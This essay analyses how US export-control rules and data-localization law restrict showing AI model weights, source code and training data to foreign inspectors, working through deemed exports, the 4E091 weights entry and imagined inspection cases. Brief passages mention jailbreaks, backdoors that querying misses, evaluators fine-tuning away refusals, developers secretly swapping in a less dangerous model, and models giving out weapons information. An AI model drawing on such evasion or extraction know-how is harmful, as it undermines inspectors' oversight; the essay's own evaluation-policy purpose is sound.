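# Export-Control and Data-Localization Law as a Barrier to Showing AI Weights and Training Data to Foreign Inspectors

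## What inspectors would need to see, and why the law is involved

In an AI inspection, someone outside the company that built an AI system examines it to check whether it is safe or whether the company has kept a rule or a promise. The inspector may be a government tester, an official of an international agency or a private evaluator. When the inspector and the company come from different countries, two bodies of law can restrict what the inspector sees. Export controls limit what technology a company may pass to foreigners, and data-localization rules limit what data may leave a country. Legislators wrote most of these rules for other things, such as missile parts, machine tools and medical records. How much the rules limit an inspection depends on what the inspector asks to see, how and in which country they would see it, and their citizenship.

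### What there is to look at

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust little by little during training until the model does its job well. The weights determine nearly all of what the model can do. The program that runs them is small by comparison, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, calls such models open-weight, and calls a model closed-weight if outsiders can reach it only through the developer's interface. Access is mostly a problem with closed-weight models, since anyone can download open-weight ones.

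An inspector can learn little from reading a large model's weights, because there are hundreds of billions of them or more and they look like noise. The inspector has to run the model and record its activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on a prompt), or fine-tune it (change its weights through further training) and see what it then produces. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still contain the knowledge to answer them, and fine-tuning can reveal it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which work on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

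Inspectors can also use the weights to check that they have tested the right model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count this among the main difficulties when one country evaluates another's AI. They propose ensuring that the weights and code being tested are the ones the developer trained or deployed.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved at various points in training. An inspector with a series of them can see when an ability appeared and what the developer was doing at the time. After an accident, an investigator can subtract one set of weights from another to find what a round of training changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists this "weight differencing" among the techniques available to someone with access to a model's internals. But each checkpoint is a complete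 set of weights, and a late one is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

Unlike model weights, source code is readable by people. It consists of the programs that prepare the data, train the model and serve it to users. An inspector can learn from it the model's architecture, the training method, and where the safety filters are and what they catch. A skilled inspector can also remember much of this and take it away without copying anything.

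Training data is the text, images, code and other material a model learned from, and it helps an inspector guess what dangerous knowledge the model may have learned. Charnock and colleagues grade how much a developer might disclose about this data. At the lowest level, the developer names the topics and websites it left out. A more open developer also gives the proportion of dual-use material (material with both harmless and harmful applications) and estimates how much of it the filters missed. At the highest level, the developer gives a full numerical breakdown, explains how it chose and cleaned the data, and lets the evaluator run controlled searches, but does not hand over a copy.

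Training logs record which chips ran, for how long, on which job and with what settings. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare the computing power a company declared with the amount in its logs, which could expose an undeclared training run. But a company can falsify logs. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger check, in which the inspector re-runs part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call such a data centre "a tall order". For the re-run, the inspector needs the code, the data for that stretch of training and the checkpoint at which it began, in addition to the logs.

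### From questions to a copy

The weakest form of access, which may be called service access, lets inspectors query the model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Evaluators have used it to find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The test can reveal more if the developer switches off its filters or supplies a version that was not trained to refuse requests. But inspectors can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and Charnock and colleagues note that querying has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

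Evaluators call this kind of testing "black-box", and call access "grey-box" or "white-box" when they can see some or all of the model's internals. These terms describe how much an inspector can see but don't specify where the weights are, which a lawyer needs to know. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can let evaluators run quite deep tests through a network interface, including fine-tuning the model and examining its activations, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even so, researchers have worked out facts about a model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and an evaluator with deeper access might reconstruct some of the weights.

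Supervised viewing is the next level of access. The inspector visits the developer's premises, reads code, logs and data samples on its screens, and runs analyses of the weights on its computers while staff watch. The inspector leaves with notes and memories. Other industries do this routinely, using reading rooms, escorts and background checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material on site to just a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

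The strongest form of access is custody, where the inspector holds a copy of the model. The inspector can then run any test unobserved, take as long as necessary, and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model. Custody makes most sense when the inspector distrusts the developer, since a developer that controls the machines could secretly substitute a less dangerous model. The drawback is that the weights might be stolen from a second place, and the developer has no sure way to get them back. Brundage and colleagues want deep access for auditors but list only "privacy-preserving access" for the weights themselves, so inspectors who require custody are asking for more than some of the strongest advocates of auditing do.

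### Who would do the inspecting

National institutes already test models by agreement with the developers. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, which examines new American models before their release. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. The British institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill is not always enough. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days.

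Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do comparable work under contract or by invitation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, because competing governments are unlikely to grant each other deep access, independent auditors might serve as go-betweens and confirm that each side is keeping to agreed rules. The idea seems sensible, but export rules depend partly on the citizenship of an auditor's staff, which the auditor's independence does not change.

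No international inspectorate for AI exists, so an agency with its own inspectors, premises and legal privileges is hypothetical. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop it within a year. In September a candidate for his post had gone further and called for regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). All of this is still at the proposal stage, and some of the proposals include inspection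 under a treaty.

### Two kinds of law and three answers

Export-control laws restrict which goods, software and technology may go to foreigners. Typically, the government keeps a list of controlled items, and a company needs a licence to send them to some or all destinations. States built these systems around weapons and civilian goods with military uses, then extended them to knowledge, so e-mailing a blueprint can count as an export. The United States has two main sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms and related technical data. China has its own lists, including a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export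 only with a permit. This kind of law has already affected AI developers. In June 2026, Anthropic revoked access to two of its models over a Commerce Department directive, an episode that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) mentions.

Data localization is a legal duty to keep data inside a country, or to meet certain conditions before it leaves. European rules on sending personal data abroad exist to protect the people the data describes. China's Data Security Law is also concerned with national security and the public interest, and it singles out "important data" and the more tightly guarded "core data". Under any such law, it is hard for a developer to show an official that its training data contains nothing from a protected class. A collection of billions of web pages and documents will contain names, health complaints, maps and company papers,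 and the developer may be unable to list what is in it.

An inspection can fall into one of three legal categories. The developer may be free to grant access without asking any official, though it may have to keep records. Access may require permission, such as an export licence or a government's approval of a data transfer. Or the law may forbid access, in which case no official has the power to allow it, and only a treaty or a change in the law would help.

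A requirement to get permission amounts to a ban if officials refuse every application as a matter of policy, and a slow approval may be little better. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had about a week. A licence that takes two months would arrive long after such a test was over. A single inspection can also fall under the laws of two countries, and the developer then has to satisfy both.

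### Four imagined inspections

Access that looks harmless under one rule can look prohibited under another, so each of the four cases below uses a fixed set of facts. The "agency" in these cases is an imagined international body with staff of many nationalities.

- **Case A.** A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute, sitting in London, queries an American developer's unreleased model over a network. The weights stay on servers in the United States.
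- **Case B.** A Chinese citizen who works for the agency, and who has no right of permanent residence in the United States, visits an American developer's office there. Under supervision, the inspector views the model's weights and source code and takes no copy.
- **Case C.** An American developer sends a copy of its model's weights to the agency's secure site in Vienna, where the agency's staff can run it themselves. (Vienna is the seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check how states use nuclear material.)
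- **Case D.** A foreign inspector reads a Chinese developer's training data at the developer's office in Beijing. No copy leaves the building.

Case C is an export in the everyday sense, since the weights cross a border. In case A, only the questions and the model's replies cross one. Cases B and D are more unusual, because nothing crosses a border until the inspector goes home with what they have learned. Case D also involves Chinese law, and there it may matter a good deal whether the inspector works for the agency, a private firm or a foreign government.

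## When showing something to a foreigner counts as an export under US rules

Under the EAR, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. An American engineer who explains a manufacturing process to a German visitor in Ohio, for example, may be exporting technology to Germany. Cases A, B and C all involve an American developer, whose lawyers would first have to work out whether any part of the inspection is an export.

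A transfer can count as an export without requiring a licence, and American companies export most goods without one. BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that defines these terms, warns that an item can be "subject to the EAR" even if no licence requirement applies to it. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on what the item is, which country it goes to, who will use it and for what. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* compares two exports of the same technology. A company might need no licence to send it to a Canadian in Canada, while the law might forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia.

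The EAR cover nearly all items in the United States and nearly all US-origin items abroad. They exclude published information and software, so inspectors can usually examine an open-weight model without raising an export question. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which BIS's *Deemed Exports* defines as research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. An evaluator who plans to publish may be able to rely on this exclusion for the findings, but it does not cover unpublished weights or code that a developer supplies for the work.

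### Sending, passing on and showing

The present definitions date from 2016, when BIS brought its terms closer to those of the ITAR in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The plainest kind of export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A developer exports a file by e-mailing it to London, by copying it to a server in Ireland, or by letting an employee carry it abroad on a laptop. (There is an exception for files that the sender encrypts from end to end, under certain conditions.)

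American rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. The agency in Vienna would make one if it forwarded its copy of the weights to a laboratory in Geneva, even if no American took part. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The agency would make one if it lent its copy to an Austrian university, or if it obtained the weights for safety tests and then started using the model to write its own software.

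A release happens when a foreign person learns technology or source code, either through "visual or other inspection" or through a spoken or written exchange. Reading code on someone else's screen is enough, and so is discussing it by telephone. An inspection counts only if it reveals the technology or code, so letting a visitor walk past the servers that hold the code is not a release. Under a related rule, anyone who passes on a password or decryption key, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same kind of permission as for handing over the technology or software itself.

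The EAR treat a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Boston College's guide *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways this can happen, and an inspection would normally include all three. The definition also covers "otherwise transferring" technology or source code, so handing a foreign visitor a disk would probably count even if the visitor never opened it. The same idea applies to releases abroad, which are called deemed reexports. If an Egyptian member of the agency's staff read American source code in Vienna, that would be a reexport to Egypt.

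### Who is a foreign person, and of which country

American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, and neither are "protected individuals", who include refugees and people granted asylum in the United States. The deemed-export rule therefore doesn't apply to a Chinese citizen with an American green card. Organizations can also be foreign persons, and the EAR definition expressly includes foreign governments and international organizations.

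Under the EAR, a foreign person's nationality is their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An inspector who was born in Iran and later became a Swedish citizen counts as Swedish, and a Chinese citizen who has since gained permanent residency in Austria counts as Austrian. The ITAR are stricter. As Boston College explains, they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Under the EAR, a developer that cannot show its code to one inspector might be able to show it to a colleague from another country, though an agency may not want developers choosing its inspectors.

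Developers already deal with this rule because many of their engineers are foreign. Just Security describes the usual method, a "technology control plan" under which the company screens staff, logs their use of internal models and restricts their access. A developer whose Chinese engineers work on its source code should already know whether it needs a licence to show that code to a Chinese citizen. For an inspector, it also has to consider the inspector's employer, because some licence requirements depend on who will end up with the technology.

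### What kind of thing are weights?

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. A foreigner in California may receive a compiled program without a deemed export, although taking it home would be an export. So how the law classifies weights matters a good deal when an inspector visits the developer's office.

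| If weights are | Sending a copy abroad is | Showing them to a foreign person in the United States is |
|---|---|---|
| technology | an export | a deemed export, if the viewer learns the technology |
| source code | an export | a deemed export, if the viewer learns the code |
| object code | an export | not an export |
| neither technology nor software | outside the EAR | outside the EAR |

The argument that weights count as "technology" starts from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS acts. The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. Guidance from the University of Pittsburgh lists models, formulae and tables among the forms this information can take. Weights are an enormous table of numbers, and the model can't run without them. The word "models" is weak evidence, though. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce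 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), traces it back to at least 1996, when its drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of today's AI.

BIS's own control list provides better evidence. In January 2025 the agency added an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. The letter in the number shows the kind of item. Encryption software, for instance, is 5D002 and encryption technology is 5E002, so by choosing an E the agency classed weights as technology. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), but it is still the clearest sign of how the agency thinks about weights.

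The weak point in this argument is that technology is normally information about some other thing. A blueprint is technology for making a turbine, but it is hard to say what weights are technology for, since they are most of the AI model itself. Mayer Brown raise this objection to a 2026 government letter that treated two models as controlled items without identifying what the models were needed to develop, produce or use. They also note that the EAR use "required" where the statute has "necessary". "Required" is narrower, since the EAR limit it to information peculiarly responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. One possible reply is that developers use weights to fine-tune one model into another, or to train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and that for this purpose the weights are information needed to develop software.

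The EAR define software in terms of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions. Weights contain no instructions. A separate program reads them and multiplies them by the user's input, much as a picture viewer reads a photograph, though weights are more important than this comparison suggests because nearly everything the model can do comes from them. The argument for classifying weights as software is that they behave like a compiled program, since changing them changes what the computer does.

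If weights are software, they look much more like object code than source code. Nobody writes them by hand or reads them, and an automatic process produces them from code and data that people wrote. Weights do resemble source code in one way, because developers usually change a model by working on its weights, as programmers change a program by editing its source code. But calling weights "source code" for that reason stretches the term's ordinary meaning quite far. The exemption for object code presumably exists because people learn little by looking at it, and the same is true of weights.

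The last row of the table covers the possibility that weights are just data, neither technology nor software. Under Part 734, information that does not meet the definition of technology is generally not subject to the EAR, so if weights were just data, BIS's rules would let a developer send them anywhere. Relying on this would be rash, since BIS has already put weights on its control list once. BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, its list of the rulings it has chosen to publish, includes nothing on the question. Until BIS or a court settles it, a cautious developer would treat weights as technology, the classification that BIS chose in 2025 and one of the two that restrict inspections most.

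### Using a model without receiving it

An inspector with service access never receives the weights, so the difficulty of classifying them may not arise. BIS has long held that using software on someone else's computer does not count as exporting it. It set out this position in three advisory opinions, which are replies to companies that asked how the rules applied to their plans.

The first, in January 2009, concerned companies that rent out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the EAR do not cover this service, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider does not have to ask about the customer's nationality. But if it also sends the customer a program that is subject to the EAR, it exports that program. Unpublished manuals and technical advice can count as technology, so sending them can also be an export. An AI developer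 that gave a foreign tester both access to the service and a confidential description of the model's architecture would have to consider separately whether sharing the description was an export.

BIS also made clear that an act can need a licence without being an export. Americans need one before they knowingly help anyone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries with missiles, even if they provide only a service. The Treasury Department has its own sanctions on services to particular countries and people. The opinion gave only BIS's position, as another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), pointed out. It also applied only to the facts the company had described.

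In 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud company makes a deemed export if its foreign technicians see controlled technology in customers' files. According to Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the agency reasoned that it does not, because the company is not an "exporter." Clif Burns, the lawyer who wrote the blog, objected that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. His objection seems right. Even if the agency's reasoning holds, it gives AI developers little help, because a cloud company is storing its customers' technology, while a developer would be showing an inspector its own.

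The third opinion fits AI best. A company had asked about an online shop whose customers use programs on the shop's servers without downloading them. The customer sends data to the server and the server sends back a result. BIS wrote in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that "there is no export of software". The company also asked about foreign governments using certain encryption programs this way, and BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence because there was no export. This is useful to foreign government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

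A commentary on this opinion, Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, observes that the foreign customer uses the program as if it were on their own computer. That is true for most customers but less so for AI inspectors, who often want to take a model apart or retrain it, which an ordinary network connection does not let them do. The developer can also end access to the service at any moment, but it cannot end access to a copy that someone else holds.

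All three opinions were still on BIS's list in 2026, and Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry rely on them. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department took the opposite view in a letter to Anthropic, treating network access to the company's models as a release.

In November 2026 BIS issued a general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requiring licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is narrower than its title suggests, because the licence applies to the chips and the rule does not make using a computer from abroad an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old position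 without entirely overturning it. The rule is not aimed at anything like a British tester querying a model on American servers.

BIS wrote in 2014 that remote use involves no export of software but that "there may be export of technology", which it did not explain. This would seldom matter with an ordinary program, but a language model can write out technical instructions that are themselves subject to control. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an export-control expert, asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. In at least one category, every model answered straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, with information that the ITAR would probably control. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so the tests don't show that the information was accurate. The article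 argues that the EAR's definition of technology also covers what a model writes, and that the developer would be the exporter even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

Much of what a model writes repeats published material, which the EAR do not regulate. But a model can combine scattered facts into something unpublished, and a private answer to one user is not a publication. Inspectors who test for dangerous capabilities look for such answers, often using a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. A test that finds a dangerous capability may therefore be more likely to cause an export than one that finds none.

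### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clear power over remote use. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities the department can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. It covers such access only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

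The bill could lead to a licence requirement only after the department wrote regulations, and the department would have to keep two committees of Congress informed as it did so. Its powers would be broad, though, because the definition covers reckless or negligent access as well as deliberate access, and doesn't require the foreign person to be abroad. A French evaluator in San Francisco who queried a model on servers in Virginia could fall within it. "Item" is the EAR's general word for goods, software and technology. If weights are any of these, service access to a model could need a licence, and the developer could no longer avoid that question by keeping the weights on its own servers.

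The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, introduced in December 2025. The House bill was still in committee in August 2026. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

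Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today, since otherwise Congress would have no reason to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because legislators sometimes legislate just to settle doubt about existing law, and only one chamber has approved this bill. BIS's opinions are better evidence of what the existing rules mean.

### Cases A, B and C

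In case A, the tester in London uses a model whose weights stay in the United States. Under BIS's long-standing view, this is not an export of the model, even though the tester works for a government. But if a reply contains unpublished technology that is subject to the EAR, the developer has probably exported that technology to Britain. The same is true of any confidential technical documents the developer sends to help with the test. Deeper service access makes an export more likely. A tester who can record the model's activations, or work out its internal dimensions from the probabilities it returns, may be learning how the developer built it, and that information could be technology even if the weights are not.

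Showing the source code is enough to make Case B a deemed export to China. The inspector is a foreign person who reads the code on a screen and learns from it, even if they take no copy. The export would be to another country only if the inspector had become a citizen or permanent resident there since acquiring Chinese citizenship. If the developer showed only the weights, the answer would be much less clear. Viewing them is not a deemed export if they are object code, and even if they are technology, someone who looks at a few screens of numbers learns hardly any of it. But an inspector who spends a week running analyses on the weights may learn a great deal, and staff who explain the results release whatever technology they describe.

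The visit can lead to further exports. If the inspector takes notes containing technology back to Vienna, that is also an export. Discussing the developer's training method with a Brazilian colleague there could be a deemed reexport to Brazil. The agency would therefore have to consider who may read the inspector's report as well as who may visit.

If the EAR covers weights at all, Case C is an export because the developer sends them out of the United States, whether they are technology, source code or object code. The weights would remain subject to US rules in Vienna, so the agency could need permission to move them to another country, give them to someone else or use them for a new purpose.

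The classification does matter inside the agency. Showing the weights to staff of other nationalities is not a deemed reexport if the weights are object code, but if they are technology, it may be one for each staff member who is not Austrian. Part 734 contains some exceptions for foreign organizations whose own access is lawful. One lets staff see the technology if the EAR would allow its export to their own countries without a licence or under a standing exception. Another covers permanent employees who are nationals only of certain close American partners, if they see the technology in one of those countries or in the United States.

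For other permanent employees, the organization can rely on a security clearance from the host government. Alternatively, it can screen them for substantive contacts in countries under a US arms embargo and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. It must then keep the screening records for at least five years and show them to American investigators on request. Under the rule, such contacts create a presumption that the employee poses a risk, and a Chinese inspector with colleagues and professional ties in China would probably have them. A private company might accept these terms, but an international agency, whose staff are supposed to be independent of any one government, would find it hard to show the United States its files on them.

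## Whether model weights are on the US control list

Once a developer knows that an inspection involves an export, it has to find out whether that export needs a licence, starting with the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. The list had an entry for the weights of the most heavily trained AI models from January 2025 until BIS removed it in November 2026. Most exports of weights to inspectors therefore no longer need a licence, although several other rules apply even to items that are not on any list.

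### How the list works

The list has ten categories, such as electronics, computers and aerospace, and each category has divisions for equipment, materials, software and technology. An entry's number begins with its category number, so 4E091 was in category 4, computers. The entry describes the item, often with a numerical threshold, and gives one or more reasons for controlling it. Common reasons include nuclear proliferation and "regional stability", a broad heading for items that could upset the military balance in a region.

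The exporter usually checks these reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. Some entries set their own licence requirement instead, as the entry for weights did. If the item needs a licence, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet certain conditions. Otherwise it applies to BIS for a licence. BIS often states in its rules how officials will lean when they review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

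Items subject to the EAR that match no entry are classified as EAR99. Most ordinary American products are EAR99, and companies can send them to most countries without a licence. Exporters normally classify their own items, though they can ask BIS to confirm the result.

### The entry of January 2025

BIS created 4E091 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its final days. The rule was mostly about chips, but BIS also wanted to control finished models, noting that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". It also hoped to gain time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide.

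The entry covered the weights ("parameters") of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, the mathematical steps of training, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Fine-tuning counted towards the total but collecting the data did not, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

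Running together, 30,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months. That was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so the entry covered no existing model. It would soon have covered some, since BIS observed that leading developers were increasing their training compute several-fold each year.

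BIS used the number of operations in a model's training as a proxy for its capability. This number is easy to check against a company's records, and the developer knows it before anyone tests the model. But it is a rough proxy, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

A developer needed a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country, including Canada and Britain. The rule, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the same requirement to reexports and in-country transfers. It also covered many foreign models, because weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR became subject to the EAR themselves and remained so after fine-tuning. A French company might therefore have needed American permission to send its own model to the agency in Vienna.

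### Trusted countries and trusted employers

One licence exception to the worldwide requirement let organizations receive weights without a licence if they, or their ultimate parent, were headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other places: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and a dozen European countries, including Britain, France and Germany. The exception also covered their sites in most other countries, so a British company could receive weights at a data centre in Brazil, but it excluded sites in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Brazilian company could not use the exception, even for a data centre in London.

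The recipient also had to store the weights in a facility that met American security standards. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organization used. An accredited assessor had to certify compliance with the main security standard every year. The staff rules would have been the hardest for an international agency to accept. They denied unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and international inspectorates recruit many of their experts from governments.

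BIS would presume denial of license applications for organizations based anywhere else. Neither Austria nor Switzerland, which host much of the United Nations system, was among the trusted countries, so an agency headquartered in Vienna would have had to overcome that presumption, however good its security. Perkins Coie notes that the trusted-country exception was the only one available for weights, and it did not mention safety testing.

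A separate exemption for deemed exports let a developer release weights without a licence to the "permanent regular employees" of an organization headquartered in a trusted country, whatever their citizenship. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could therefore keep working with the weights, but one on the agency's staff could not have relied on the exemption, because the agency was not headquartered in a trusted country.

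BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on people abroad using even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. The British tester in case A would therefore have needed no licence for the weights, even if BIS had enforced the entry in full.

### Open models, and closed models that trail them

The entry did not cover open-weight models. It also excluded some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the reasoning that there is little point in guarding weights when foreigners can download an equally capable model. A closed model was excluded if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the entry would not have covered a closed model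 trained with 2 × 10^26. The effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved.

This test compared amounts of training and ignored the closed model's scores, so an unusually efficient developer could in principle have built a closed model that beat every open one but was not controlled. BIS offered to confirm a developer's calculation on request, which would have helped because nobody knows exactly how many operations are needed to match a rival's model.

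Many companies train an open model further and keep the result private. According to Perkins Coie, the entry covered such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the extra training would have had to exceed about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, assuming that no better open model exists and that "total" includes the extra training.

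| Extra training | Total | 25% of total | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | Yes |

In each row, 25% of the total is more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the percentage sets the limit. The company exceeds that limit when its extra training is more than a third of the original training, here about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. On this reading the fixed figure never matters, because 25% of the main threshold of 10^26 is exactly 2.5 × 10^25, and a model with a smaller total is below that threshold anyway. The fixed figure could matter only if "total" meant the open model's original training.

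An evaluator who fine-tunes an open model to remove its refusals uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into training the original. The control-list entry would therefore not have covered the altered copy, even if the evaluator kept it secret.

### How the entry ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due on 15 May and promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and several American allies had protested against the rule.

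The formal rescission took another 18 months. Until then, the entry remained in the regulations, though the agency had said it would not enforce it. That assurance was probably enough for everyday business, but less reassuring for a company considering sending its most valuable file, the model weights, to a foreign inspectorate, because an agency can change its enforcement policy faster than its rules. The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect and removed 4E091 along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

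The new rule regulates chips and the computing power they provide, chiefly by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. This is roughly 760 high-end chips by the conversion Perkins Coie used in 2025. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. Services that recommend products or posts, like those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

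The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. This could affect where an inspectorate is based, since the list includes Singapore but not Austria. An international agency that chose Singapore as a neutral place to run both American and Chinese models would need a licence for its chips, even though the American weights needed none.

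The new rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to make that change. The change does not affect which systems the rule covers. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the rule uses the term for chips already on sale. Unusually, the agency's press release, BIS (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

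### What still restricts unlisted weights

Now that 4E091 is gone, the list has no entry written for model weights. If weights are subject to the EAR at all, those of a general-purpose model are most likely EAR99. The weights of a specialized model could still match an older entry, such as those covering technology for developing certain missiles or some kinds of intrusion software (programs that break into computers). A developer that trained a model specifically for such work would have to consider whether the weights were "required" for it. The argument that they are "required" is much weaker for a general model that is good at hacking, because the EAR define that word narrowly.

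EAR99 items are still subject to several broader restrictions. The broadest are the embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea, under which an exporter can need a licence for even trivial goods. Even if the first shipment of the weights to Vienna needed no licence, the agency might need one to forward its copy to an office in Tehran.

Other restrictions depend on who receives the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, universities and institutes that it considers a risk, and sending them even EAR99 items usually requires a licence. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to affiliates of the listed organizations, then suspended that change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has renewed the suspension, a developer now has to check who owns a private evaluator as well as whether the evaluator is listed.

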